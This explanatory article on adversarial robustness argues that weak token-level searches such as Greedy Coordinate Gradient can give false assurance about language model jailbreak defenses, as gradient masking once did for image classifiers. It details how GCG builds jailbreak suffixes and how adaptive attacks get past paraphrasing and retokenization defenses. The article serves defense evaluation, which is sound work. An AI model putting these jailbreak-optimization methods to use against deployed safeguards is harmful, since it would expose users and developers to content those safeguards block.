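# Weak token search and false assurance in language model defenses: the parallel with gradient masking

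## How adversarial inputs are found in images and in text

An adversarial input is one built to make a machine learning model do what its developer tried to prevent. For an image classifier, it may be a photograph that the classifier mislabels because of pixel changes too small to see. For a chatbot, it is usually text that draws out an answer the developer trained the model to refuse. Developers search for such inputs themselves to test a defense, but if they find none, either none exist or the search was too weak. Researchers who attacked image classifiers met this problem in the 2010s, when some apparently robust models turned out to suffer from gradient masking: the gradients that guide an attack no longer pointed towards the adversarial inputs, which still existed. Whether tests of language models have a similar weakness depends a good deal on how the searches work, and text is much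 harder to search than images.

An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, and can compute anything from them. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to classify attacks on chatbots. White-box attacks typically use gradients, while black-box attacks include handwritten role-play prompts and a method in which a second language model repeatedly refines a prompt based on the target's replies. A developer testing its own model has white-box access, even if its users have only black-box access.

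A jailbreak is an adversarial input that gets a chatbot to comply with a request its safety training should have made it refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material the model reads for a user, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as though the user had written them.

Papers on such attacks usually report an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which a specified judge finds that the attack produced the forbidden output. The judge may be a string comparison, a person or another model, and the choice matters. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced two tests. The first used 500 harmful strings and counted only exact reproductions. The second used 500 harmful instructions and counted any reasonable attempt to comply, which a human sometimes had to judge.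 On the first 100 cases of each test, the same attack against Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, scored 88% on the strings and 99% on the instructions.

### Gradient descent on pixels

An image is a grid of numbers, and an attacker can change each one slightly. To choose the changes, the attacker needs a loss, which is a score that measures how badly the model is doing at some task. The simplest attack uses the training loss, which is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability, and changes the image to increase it. An attacker who wants a specific wrong label instead reduces the loss on that label.

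The gradient is the list of slopes of this loss, one for each pixel: how fast the loss would rise if that pixel alone became slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network, the same computation that training uses, gives all the slopes at once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack with a single step. Their fast gradient sign method shifts every pixel by the same small amount ε, up where the slope is positive and down where it is negative:

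x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that a small change to an image can have a large effect because the changes to individual inputs add up. Suppose a unit in the network computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average magnitude m. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by ε·m·n. The total grows with the number of inputs even though none moves by more than ε, and a color image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs. In the paper's best-known demonstration, ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can store. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, a shift of 0.25 gave a simple classifier an error rate of 99.9%.

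A single step is fast but crude. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that the method's inventors designed it for speed rather than to find the best attack, and describes a refinement that takes several smaller steps. A slope is accurate only near the point where the attacker measured it, so the attacker measures again after each small step and uses the new slopes to choose the next one.

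In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made this procedure, called projected gradient descent, the standard one. Each round computes the gradient at the current image, moves every pixel by a small fixed amount, and pulls any pixel that has changed too much back to the limit. For digits, they used 40 steps of 0.01 and allowed a total change of 0.3 per pixel. For CIFAR10, a set of small color photographs, they trained with 7 steps of 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, allowed a total change of 8, and used 20 steps for their hardest test.

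The extra steps make the attack more effective. One of their CIFAR10 networks, trained to resist attack, labeled 87.3% of unaltered photographs correctly. The same network's accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against 7 steps and 45.8% against 20 steps. Each of these accuracies under attack is an upper bound on the network's accuracy against the worst inputs in the allowed set, because a better search could find more errors but could not undo those already found.

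Mądry and colleagues also had some reason to think their search was not missing much. They restarted it from 100,000 random points for a handful of images, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They noted that an isolated, much worse input could still exist, but the result suggests that a gradient attack would have trouble finding it.

### Why text has no small steps

A language model reads tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a plain-language account by Zou, Wang and colleagues of their attack, puts the vocabulary of models such as Meta's Llama at about 32,000 tokens. The model first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with an embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the network can compute with. This lookup is equivalent to multiplying the table by a one-hot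 vector, a list of 32,000 entries with a one at the token's place and zeros everywhere else.

The list that represents a token doesn't have to be a single 1 with 0s everywhere else for the model's arithmetic to work. In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) feed their models lists of probabilities, so that an entry of 0.9 for one token and 0.1 for another gives the corresponding weighted average of their embeddings. The model can process this blend, so its loss has a slope in every direction. But no user can type a blend of tokens. Rounding a pixel value of 127.3 to 127 does little harm, whereas a blend has to be replaced with a real token, and the nearest one may be far from it.

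*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a successful attack that optimizes an embedding directly, without requiring it to match a real token. When the researchers rounded the optimized embedding to those of the nearest real tokens, the attack consistently failed, because rounding often moved the embedding farther than the attack could tolerate.

For some years, attacks on text were less effective than attacks on images. Guo and colleagues noted that arguably the best existing attack on BERT, a widely used language model, cut its accuracy at classifying news articles from 94.2% to 10.6%, whereas image attacks could reduce accuracy to zero on almost any task. They suspected that the text attacks were weaker because of their search methods, which mostly swapped words by rules of thumb and didn't use gradients. Their own gradient-based attack cut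 the same model's accuracy to 2.5%, which showed that at least part of its apparent robustness was due to weak search methods.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Four earlier methods supplied most of the pieces of the attack that later became standard. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses the gradient with respect to one-hot vectors to estimate, from one forward and one backward pass, which single character swap would most increase a text classifier's loss. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) uses such an estimate only to shortlist tokens for one position, then runs the model on every candidate to find the best. GBDA (Guo and colleagues) runs ordinary gradient descent on a table of token probabilities, then samples real texts from the result. ARCA, introduced in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues,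 2023), searches over the prompt and the model's output together, one token at a time. It averages gradients taken at several random tokens because a single estimate gets worse farther from the token where it was taken.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) followed in July 2023. It is a token-level optimizer, an algorithm that searches for an adversarial input by replacing individual tokens, and it needs white-box access. Zou and colleagues leave the user's forbidden request unchanged and append a 20-token suffix that starts as filler. GCG then changes the suffix one token at a time.

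Its loss does not measure harm. It measures how unlikely the model is to begin its reply with a fixed affirmative opening that restates the request. If t₁ to t_H are the tokens of that opening and x is the whole prompt, suffix included, then

L(x) = −[log p(t₁ | x) + log p(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + log p(t_H | x, t₁, …, t_H₋₁)]

Zou and colleagues targeted the opening of a compliant reply because earlier jailbreaks had shown that a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. They avoided targeting a complete harmful answer because a request has many possible answers, and the model may assign a higher probability to a different one. They also avoided targeting only the first word, since a suffix could produce an affirmative first word by telling the model to ignore the request and do something harmless. The opening is still a proxy for compliance. A suffix that made the model comply in other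 words would score badly, and one with a low loss can fail when the model generates its full reply.

Each step of the search then runs as follows.

1. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector at each suffix position. That is a slope for each of 32,000 tokens at each of 20 positions, or 640,000 estimates of what a swap would do.
2. At every position GCG keeps the 256 tokens with the most negative slopes, those that promise the largest fall in the loss. The shortlists hold 5,120 swaps between them.
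3. It draws 512 swaps at random from the shortlists. Each changes one token at one position.
4. It runs the model on all 512 altered suffixes, a forward pass for each, and records the exact loss.
5. It adopts the swap with the lowest exact loss and starts again.

Zou and colleagues ran this for 500 steps. Nearly all the computation is in the forward passes, and a full run takes 256,000 of them. In the published pseudocode, the best candidate in each batch replaces the current suffix without a check that it lowers the loss, so the loss can rise between steps.

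GCG is nearly the same as AutoPrompt, but it spreads its batch over all positions instead of picking one position first and using the whole batch there. With the same shortlist length, batch size of 512 and number of steps, AutoPrompt produced 25% of the harmful strings on Vicuna-7B and GCG produced 88%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, AutoPrompt produced 3% and GCG 57%. GBDA produced none on either model. A developer who had tested Llama-2 with AutoPrompt alone would have measured a 3% success rate and might well have found it reassuring.

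In the same paper, Zou and colleagues took suffixes optimized on open models and tested them on closed models through black-box access. Some of the prompts failed on GPT-3.5. One of the researchers then reworded the readable part of those prompts by hand, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and nearly all of them worked. These models are too old to represent current ones, but the result shows how much brief manual rephrasing can add to what an optimizer finds.

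### When the slope misleads

GCG chooses its shortlist as if a token swap were a small step. Suppose an embedding is a single number e, the loss is (e − 1)², and the current token is at e = 0, where the loss is 1. The slope there is −2, so the gradient predicts that a move of size d will change the loss by −2d, but the real change is d² − 2d. Two other tokens in the vocabulary are at e = 1 and e = 4.

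| Move from e = 0 | Predicted change in loss | Real change in loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| to 0.1 (possible for a pixel, not for a token) | −0.2 | −0.19 |
| to the token at 1 | −2 | −1 |
| to the token at 4 | −8 | +8 |

For the tiny move, the prediction is nearly exact, which is why many small steps work on images. For the tokens at 1 and 4, it is wrong by 1 and 16 respectively. The token at 1 is the best possible input, with a loss of zero, but the gradient ranks the token at 4 first, even though that token raises the loss from 1 to 9. GCG would adopt this harmful swap if its shortlist held only one token, but it would find the right token at once if the shortlist held two and it ran a forward pass on each. A bad estimate therefore does harm when it keeps a good token off the shortlist, because GCG runs forward passes only on shortlisted tokens.

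The same thing happens in real embeddings, which have many dimensions. *TAO-Attack* (2026) explains that GCG's ranking depends on both how well a swap lines up with the downhill direction and how far away the new token is. A distant token in a roughly suitable direction can therefore outrank a nearer one in exactly the right direction.

In practice, the gradient ranks candidate tokens poorly. *Faster-GCG* (2024) compared the gradient's order with the order of the true losses, computing the real loss for the gradient's top 64 tokens every 10 steps of a 100-step run. Agreement between the two orders was 0.044, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no agreement. A penalty on distant tokens raised it to only 0.285. *ADAPT* (2026) applies this kind of search to feature visualization, which looks for text that strongly activates some part of a model. It found that the swaps that lowered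 the loss came almost evenly from all the gradient ranks. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier finding that the gradient gives GCG's search "minimal assistance".

The gradient seems to act as a coarse filter, with the forward passes doing most of the selection. *Faster-GCG* looked only at tokens already in the top 64, and the gradient could rank those poorly but still help separate them from the other 32,000. *ADAPT* sampled from the entire vocabulary and found more improvements in the ranges with lower gradients. *GlitchMiner* (2024) describes the large batches in AutoPrompt and GCG as a way to compensate for inaccurate gradients. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces GCG's gradient with a predicted one, arguing that an inexact shortlist is tolerable if the true loss decides the final swap.

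The forward passes can repair only so much. At each step, about 640,000 suffixes differ from the current one by a single token, and GCG tests 512 of them, fewer than one in a thousand. A full run tests 256,000 of the 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible 20-token suffixes.

That ratio alone is weak evidence that the search is inadequate. An attack on a handwritten digit visits only 40 of the more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ images that the rules allow, but researchers accept its results because the gradients are accurate over each small step and repeated restarts reach much the same loss. GCG's gradients are a rather poor guide to which suffixes to try, so when it fails after trying 256,000 of them, there may be good suffixes among those it passed over.

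## What failed gradient attacks meant for image classifiers

Gradients on images are normally accurate over a small step, but a defense can make them useless. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) named this effect gradient masking and showed how an attacker could get around it. The attacker sends images to the target, records the labels it returns, and trains a substitute network to give the same labels. The attacker then computes adversarial inputs on the substitute, whose gradients work, and tries them on the target.

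One defense this attack defeated was defensive distillation, a training method that seems to flatten the loss around the training images. The fast gradient sign method failed when the attacker computed the gradient on the distilled network, but succeeded when the attacker used a substitute, whatever the strength of the distillation. The adversarial inputs still existed, and distillation had only removed the gradients that pointed to them.

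The same paper found a milder case in adversarial training, which adds adversarial inputs with their correct labels to the training data. When the attacker could change pixels by 0.4, the direct attack fooled a digit classifier trained on changes of up to 0.15 per pixel 43% of the time, and the substitute attack fooled it 71% of the time. With training changes of 0.3, the direct attack succeeded more often than the substitute attack (30% against 10%), as expected for an attack with full access to the model.

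That masking was unintended, and *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) explains how training can produce it. A network trained against a one-step attack can reduce its loss either by becoming robust or by distorting the loss surface so that the single step produces a harmless image. The attack did become weak on such networks, producing images that even undefended models classified easily.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022), an informal report, gives an extreme example. One network trained against large one-step changes correctly labeled 71% of unaltered photographs and 77% of those altered by a smaller one-step attack, so the attack raised its accuracy. Against projected gradient descent with the same limit on the size of the change, its accuracy was 0%. In networks like this one, the loss rose sharply very close to the image and then fell again, so a full-length step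 overshot the peak.

### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied gradient masking that results from a defense's design, which they called obfuscated gradients. They found three causes and developed an attack technique to overcome each.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defense includes a step that has no usable slope. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel to one of ten brightness levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value where it was, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. The repair is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defense on the forward pass, but on the backward pass replaces the troublesome step with a smooth function that resembles it. Rounding changes an image very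 little, so the attacker can pretend that it changes nothing. If g is the rounding and f the classifier, then

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(u), evaluated at u = g(x)

These slopes are slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps, but it still finds adversarial inputs. The forward pass still has to use the real defense. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in on both passes, some attacks became many times weaker and others failed completely.

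Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defense. If a defense resizes each image at random, the gradient differs from one run to the next, and an attacker who uses a single run optimizes against a version of the defense that will never recur. The repair, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), averages the gradient over k random draws t₁ to t_k of the transformation:

∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) · [∇f(t₁(x)) + … + ∇f(t_k(x))]

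The paper that introduced one such defense tested it against an attack using a small, fixed set of random patterns and dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. The classifier kept 32.8% accuracy in that test. EOT reduced its accuracy to 0.0%, even though an attack counted as successful only if the classifier mislabeled the image ten times out of ten.

Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defense processes the image repeatedly before classifying it. The slope through the whole loop is the product of the slopes through each pass, so 50 passes that each halve the slope shrink it by a factor of about 10¹⁵, and 50 that each double it increase it by the same factor. Attackers can get around this with reparameterization. Here g is the loop that cleans the image. The attacker finds a differentiable function h whose outputs the loop does not change, so that g(h(z)) = h(z),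 and searches over z instead of over pixels. Since the loop would not change these images, the attacker can leave it out and differentiate f(h(z)).

### The ICLR 2018 defenses

To find out how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defenses accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially.

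| Defense | What it does | Gradient problem | Images | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | CIFAR10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compress, crop or rebuild the image | Shattered, some also stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs by their distance from their neighbors | Shattered | CIFAR10 | 5% |
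| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random units in the network | Stochastic | CIFAR10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Rescales the image and adds a random border | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards more probable images | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with one from a generative network | Vanishing or exploding | Digits | 55% |
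| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | Trains on adversarial inputs | None found | CIFAR10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains partly on another network's adversarial inputs | None found | CIFAR10 | 15% |

The allowed changes to the images differ between rows, so the table does not rank the defenses. Local intrinsic dimensionality was meant only to detect adversarial inputs, not to defend against them, and it missed inputs that the classifier mislabeled with high confidence, even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector. Cascade adversarial training survived in the sense that its claimed accuracy under attack was only 16%.

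Athalye and colleagues only partly broke Defense-GAN, which replaces each input with the nearest image its generative network can produce. They found adversarial inputs among the images the network can produce. A perfect version of the defense would pass these through unchanged and have 0% accuracy. The real version finds the nearest image only roughly, so it alters even these inputs, and a BPDA attack on it succeeded 45% of the time. Its remaining robustness therefore came from the imprecise search.

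*Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) corrected the 2018 result for that defense. It reported that the 2018 team had attacked a faulty copy, which left out the original's averaging of the network's output over many runs. Against the correct version, the attack mostly failed, even with more than 10,000 steps. But adversarial inputs computed on the undefended network succeeded 70% of the time, which suggested gradient masking. Dhillon and Carlini then kept the pruning on the forward pass and removed it from the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 0.1%. This showed that the defense was as weak as the 2018 paper had claimed, though that paper's own attack had not established it.

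### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that should make a tester suspect masking.

1. One-step attacks beat iterative ones. An iterative attack should be at least as strong, so it has probably got stuck.
2. Black-box attacks beat white-box ones, although a white-box attacker has everything a black-box attacker has and more.
3. An attack with no limit on the change falls short of 100% success. Such an attacker could turn every image into the same gray square.
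4. Random sampling finds adversarial inputs where the gradient attack finds none. The paper suggests 100,000 or more samples.
5. A much larger allowed change does not raise the success rate.

The original evaluation of thermometer encoding had shown the second sign. Combined with adversarial training, the encoding kept 80% accuracy against the evaluation's white-box attack but only 67% against adversarial inputs generated on another network. The BPDA attack reduced the combination's accuracy to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved alone.

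Other researchers began to treat the absence of all five signs as evidence that a defense was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) disputed this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, using Parametric Noise Injection as a counterexample. This defense adds random noise inside a network, in amounts that the network learns during training, and it had passed all five checks in its inventors' tests. In one setting that Popovic and colleagues tested, an adversarially trained network without the noise kept 50.9% accuracy against projected gradient descent, and a network with the noise kept 60.6%. When the attacker averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5%, about six points below that of the network without noise.

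That is a strong argument against treating the absence of the listed signs as proof that nothing is wrong. Athalye and colleagues never proposed using the list that way, and had written that the signs might not cover every case. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an EOT attack to the checks and warn that even this may not catch everything.

### Adaptive attacks and AutoAttack

An adaptive attack is designed to counter a specific defense, using knowledge of how that defense works. By 2020, nearly all new defense papers included one, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) asked whether this had solved the problem. They chose thirteen defenses from leading conferences and got around all of them using only well-known techniques. Some defenses retained a little robustness, but most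 did no better than an undefended or conventionally trained network.

One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, is designed to mask gradients. It keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the others to zero, so tiny changes to the image make the loss jump, and the slope between two jumps is almost useless to an attacker. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training and reported 50.0% accuracy after attacks of 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image at each step, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

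In other cases, the gradients worked but the attack's loss was wrong. One defense trained a separate detector for each class and chose the class whose detector gave the highest score. Its inventors tested it with an attack that tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. Raising every score equally achieves that without changing the decision, so even a perfect optimizer might have failed. Tramèr and colleagues targeted each wrong class in turn, trying to push its score above all the others, and cut accuracy from 55% to 37%. They had expected this defense to hold, and they thought their result was probably close to its true accuracy under attack because the defense was simple and because doubling the steps and adding ten restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more point.

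Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because for any given attack someone can build a weak defense that stops it. The same year, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced the most successful attempt at a standard test, AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that the tester doesn't have to tune. Two of the four are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. The suite counts an image as an error if any of the four attacks succeeds.

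The two gradient descent attacks differ in their loss. One uses the ordinary training loss, which has a weakness: when a network gives the correct label a probability of almost exactly 1, the computer rounds the slope to zero. The other uses a ratio of the scores the network assigns to the labels before turning them into probabilities. In its basic form, with z_y the correct label's score and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ the highest and third-highest scores, it is

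DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

If the scores are 10, 6 and 2, and the first is for the correct label, the ratio is −4/8, or −0.5. Multiplying all the network's scores by 1,000 changes neither its decisions nor the ratio, but it makes the gradient of the training loss disappear. One CIFAR10 network kept 79.7% accuracy when the attack used the training loss and 41.2% when it used a version of this ratio.

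Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that use no randomness. For all but one, the accuracy they measured was lower than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. Even papers that tried to follow published guidelines for testing defenses sometimes failed to test them properly. AutoAttack soon became the standard test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the RobustBench leaderboard had used it to score more than 120 defenses.

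A stronger attack can also expose masking that barely shows up in the warning signs. Gomes tested the Feature Scatter defense, which kept 67.5% accuracy against projected gradient descent and 67.0% against a black-box attack. An unlimited attack reduced accuracy to 0%, as it should. AutoAttack, with the original limit, reduced it to 39%.

Croce and Hein offered the suite as a minimum test, and it has missed many adversarial examples. On a network with k-Winners-Take-All, FAB found none and Square Attack found most of those the suite did find, but the network still had 18.5% accuracy under the full suite. Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.16% with an attack designed for that defense. The suite also can't be applied directly to defenses that reject suspicious inputs.

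### Why adversarial training held up

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) names three approaches that have survived: adversarial training, certificates and randomized smoothing. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability.

Adversarial training in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it looks for network weights θ that solve

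min over θ of the average, over the training images, of [ max over allowed δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

where y is the correct label and δ the change to the image. For every batch of images, projected gradient descent searches for the worst change against the network as it currently stands, and the network then learns from what the search found. Bending the loss surface near the image will defeat a single step, but a search that measures the slope again after each step is much harder to mislead. The network is left with little choice but to label the altered images correctly.

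A network might learn to mislead the longer search too, so this isn't a proof. But stronger attacks have lowered accuracy only a little further, which suggests that networks usually don't. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR10 network from 47.0% to 44.0%. In Gomes's tests, a network trained against the longer search scored 35% against one step, 29.5% against projected gradient descent and 27.5% against AutoAttack, whereas the network trained on single steps had fallen from 77% to 0%.

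Adversarial training depends on the strength of the attack used in training. ME-Net deletes random pixels from an image and reconstructs it, and its inventors combined this with adversarial training. Their training attack did not average over the randomness. Tramèr and colleagues used an attack that did, and accuracy fell from 50% to 32%, whereas the same network with adversarial training alone keeps more than 40%. Even well-executed adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training.

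A tester can use a certificate of robustness to calculate the most that an attack could have missed. One digit classifier in Croce and Hein's study was proven to classify 93.32% of the test images correctly under any allowed change. Under AutoAttack, it classified 93.96% correctly. Its worst-case accuracy must lie between those two figures, so AutoAttack missed adversarial inputs for at most 0.64% of the images.

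### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In 2024, "Ensemble everything everywhere" seemed to offer a fourth approach. Its defense makes several copies of an image at different resolutions, adds noise, and collects predictions from several layers of the network. It combines them with a rule called CrossMax, which subtracts the highest scores and then takes a middling score for each class, so that no single layer can dominate. Without adversarial training, the defense kept 62% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR10 and 48% on CIFAR100, a similar set with 100 classes.

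Another, more unusual argument in its favor was that when an attacker started from a blank image and followed the gradient towards "cat", the result had cat-like features. Robust networks often behave this way, so this suggested that the gradients were informative. But ME-Net had shown the same property despite having little robustness.

Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image and found many spikes, caused largely by the randomness. The original attack also missed 40% of the adversarial inputs planted in a test. They then built a stronger attack from known components, measuring the classifier's accuracy on 100 test images after adding each one.

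| Attack | CIFAR10 accuracy | CIFAR100 accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed on a copy with a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients also averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and a second adaptive one | 10.9% | 13.6% |

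The largest single improvement to the attack on CIFAR10 came from removing CrossMax from the gradient computation, which is essentially the substitute trick from 2016. Nothing in the attack was new, and the defense's inventors could have run all of it. They had relied on AutoAttack, which found adversarial inputs for about half of the CIFAR100 images, although such inputs existed for at least 86%.

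The first version of the re-evaluation also contained a serious error. Its attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the allowed change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach ten times the limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's inventors, found the bug. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the final adversarial images to disk and used a separate program to check them against the original images and the unmodified defense.

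## Does the lesson carry over to text?

The argument for applying this history to language models has three premises:

1. A search that finds no adversarial input shows only that this search, with this budget, found none.
2. Token-level optimizers such as GCG are weak searches.
3. Many claims that a defense works rest on the failure of such optimizers, or on a static attack set, which is a fixed list of earlier attack prompts that researchers reuse to test a new defense.

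If the premises are true, those claims do not establish that the defenses are robust. The defenses may still be robust, since inventors can test a sound defense badly.

### What a failed search is worth

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tried the two best text attacks of the time on Vicuna, and the attacks mostly failed. ARCA, the stronger of the two, made the model produce a chosen toxic phrase in at most 8% of cases. Either the model was robust or the attacks were too weak to show whether it was. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better attack would succeed but acknowledged they could not prove it. GCG, an attack published later that year, succeeded against Vicuna in most cases, though on a different test.

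Suppose an attack succeeds on 5 of 100 harmful requests. The remaining 95% robustness is an empirical upper bound, and the true worst-case robustness may be anywhere from 0% to 95%. Only a certificate can give a lower bound. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) describe attacks and certificates as bounds on either side of the true value, and they expect the gap between them to be wider for language models than for image classifiers. For the digit classifier that Croce and Hein tested, the gap was 0.64 percentage points.

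A failed search is still some evidence of robustness, and it is stronger evidence the more often the search finds adversarial inputs that exist. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a given request has an adversarial input. If the search finds existing inputs with probability p, then after a failure the probability that none exists is 1/(2 − p). The failure raises the tester's confidence that none exists from 50% to 91% if p is 0.9, but only to 53% if p is 0.1.

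Token-level optimizers succeed well below 100% of the time on undefended models, but that alone doesn't prove that p is low, because some models may really be robust on some requests. Better evidence comes from cases where another method succeeds after the optimizer has failed. Schwinn and colleagues point out that people still outperform automated attacks, and that another team achieved nearly 100% success by combining handwritten prompts with an optimizer. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this kind of optimization close to random search. They don't measure this, but it fits the measurements of how poorly GCG's gradient ranks tokens.

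*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways researchers test defenses. They reuse static attack sets, or they run a generic optimizer such as GCG with fairly little compute and without adapting it to the defense. Withstanding a static set is even weaker evidence of robustness than withstanding GCG, because a static set involves no search. Schwinn and colleagues doubted that outsiders would recheck many robustness claims, given how much compute attacks on language models take. Later in 2025, Nasr and colleagues rechecked twelve defenses and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

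Results like those support the stronger conclusion that particular defenses are not robust. As Athalye and colleagues noted in 2018, an attacker needs only one way around a defense, while a defender has to show that there is none. But someone who says a defense is broken has to produce a working attack, and pointing out that GCG is weak isn't enough.

### Three reasons why a search fails

GCG may fail because text is discrete, because the defense has made the search harder, or because the tester has made a mistake. Only the second cause closely resembles obfuscated gradients.

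Thermometer encoding, a defense for image classifiers, also involved a discrete step. At ten levels, it turns a pixel value of 0.66 into six ones followed by four zeros. Its inventors therefore attacked it with a search designed for discrete inputs, and a network using the encoding alone kept 50% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 0% with BPDA, replacing each jump from zero to one with a ramp. This worked because the discrete step was inside the defense, so the attacker could still change pixels slightly and get a legitimate image. With a chatbot, the attacker's own input is discrete. GCG already uses a smooth approximation when it takes the gradient with respect to one-hot vectors, but it still has to submit whole tokens.

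A defense can itself make adversarial prompts harder to find. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) had a second model paraphrase every prompt before it reached the chatbot. GCG's success rate on Vicuna fell from 79% to 5%, the same rate as with no attack. The suffixes had been built for a chatbot without a paraphraser, so this test measured only whether existing attacks still worked after paraphrasing. An attacker who has the paraphraser's parameters can first find a prompt that defeats the chatbot, then find an input that the paraphraser turns into that prompt. Jain and colleagues used GCG for the second stage, and in one demonstration the paraphraser returned all ten tokens of the adversarial prompt. This two-stage attack closely resembles the attacks on image defenses that altered the input before classifying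 it.

They also tried splitting tokens at random into smaller pieces, which cut GCG's success on Vicuna from 79% to 52%. Their attempt at an adaptive attack, which used only single characters separated by spaces, did much worse, at 11%, but they optimized it with the random splitting switched off. Experience with randomized image defenses suggests that a better test would score each candidate suffix under several random splits and average the loss.

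Mistakes in the evaluation can make a defense look better or worse than it is. Rando and colleagues note that many automated judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even when its content is harmless. A defense can also look too strong if it filters replies with a model similar to the judge. The filter then blocks the replies that the judge would count as successes and passes those that the judge would miss, so the measured attack success rate is close to zero however many harmful replies get through. According to Schwinn and colleagues, results for the same model, data and attack can also vary with how the software splits text into tokens, the template that marks the turns of a chat, and the numerical precision. Suffixes optimized under one template may fail just because the model is run under another.

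Running the same attack on the model with and without its defense helps separate these causes. If GCG succeeds 80% of the time without the defense and 5% with it, the discreteness of text cannot explain the drop, because text is equally discrete in both runs. The defense may have removed adversarial inputs or made them harder to find, or the tester may have broken something while adding the defense.

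### Missed inputs and untested inputs

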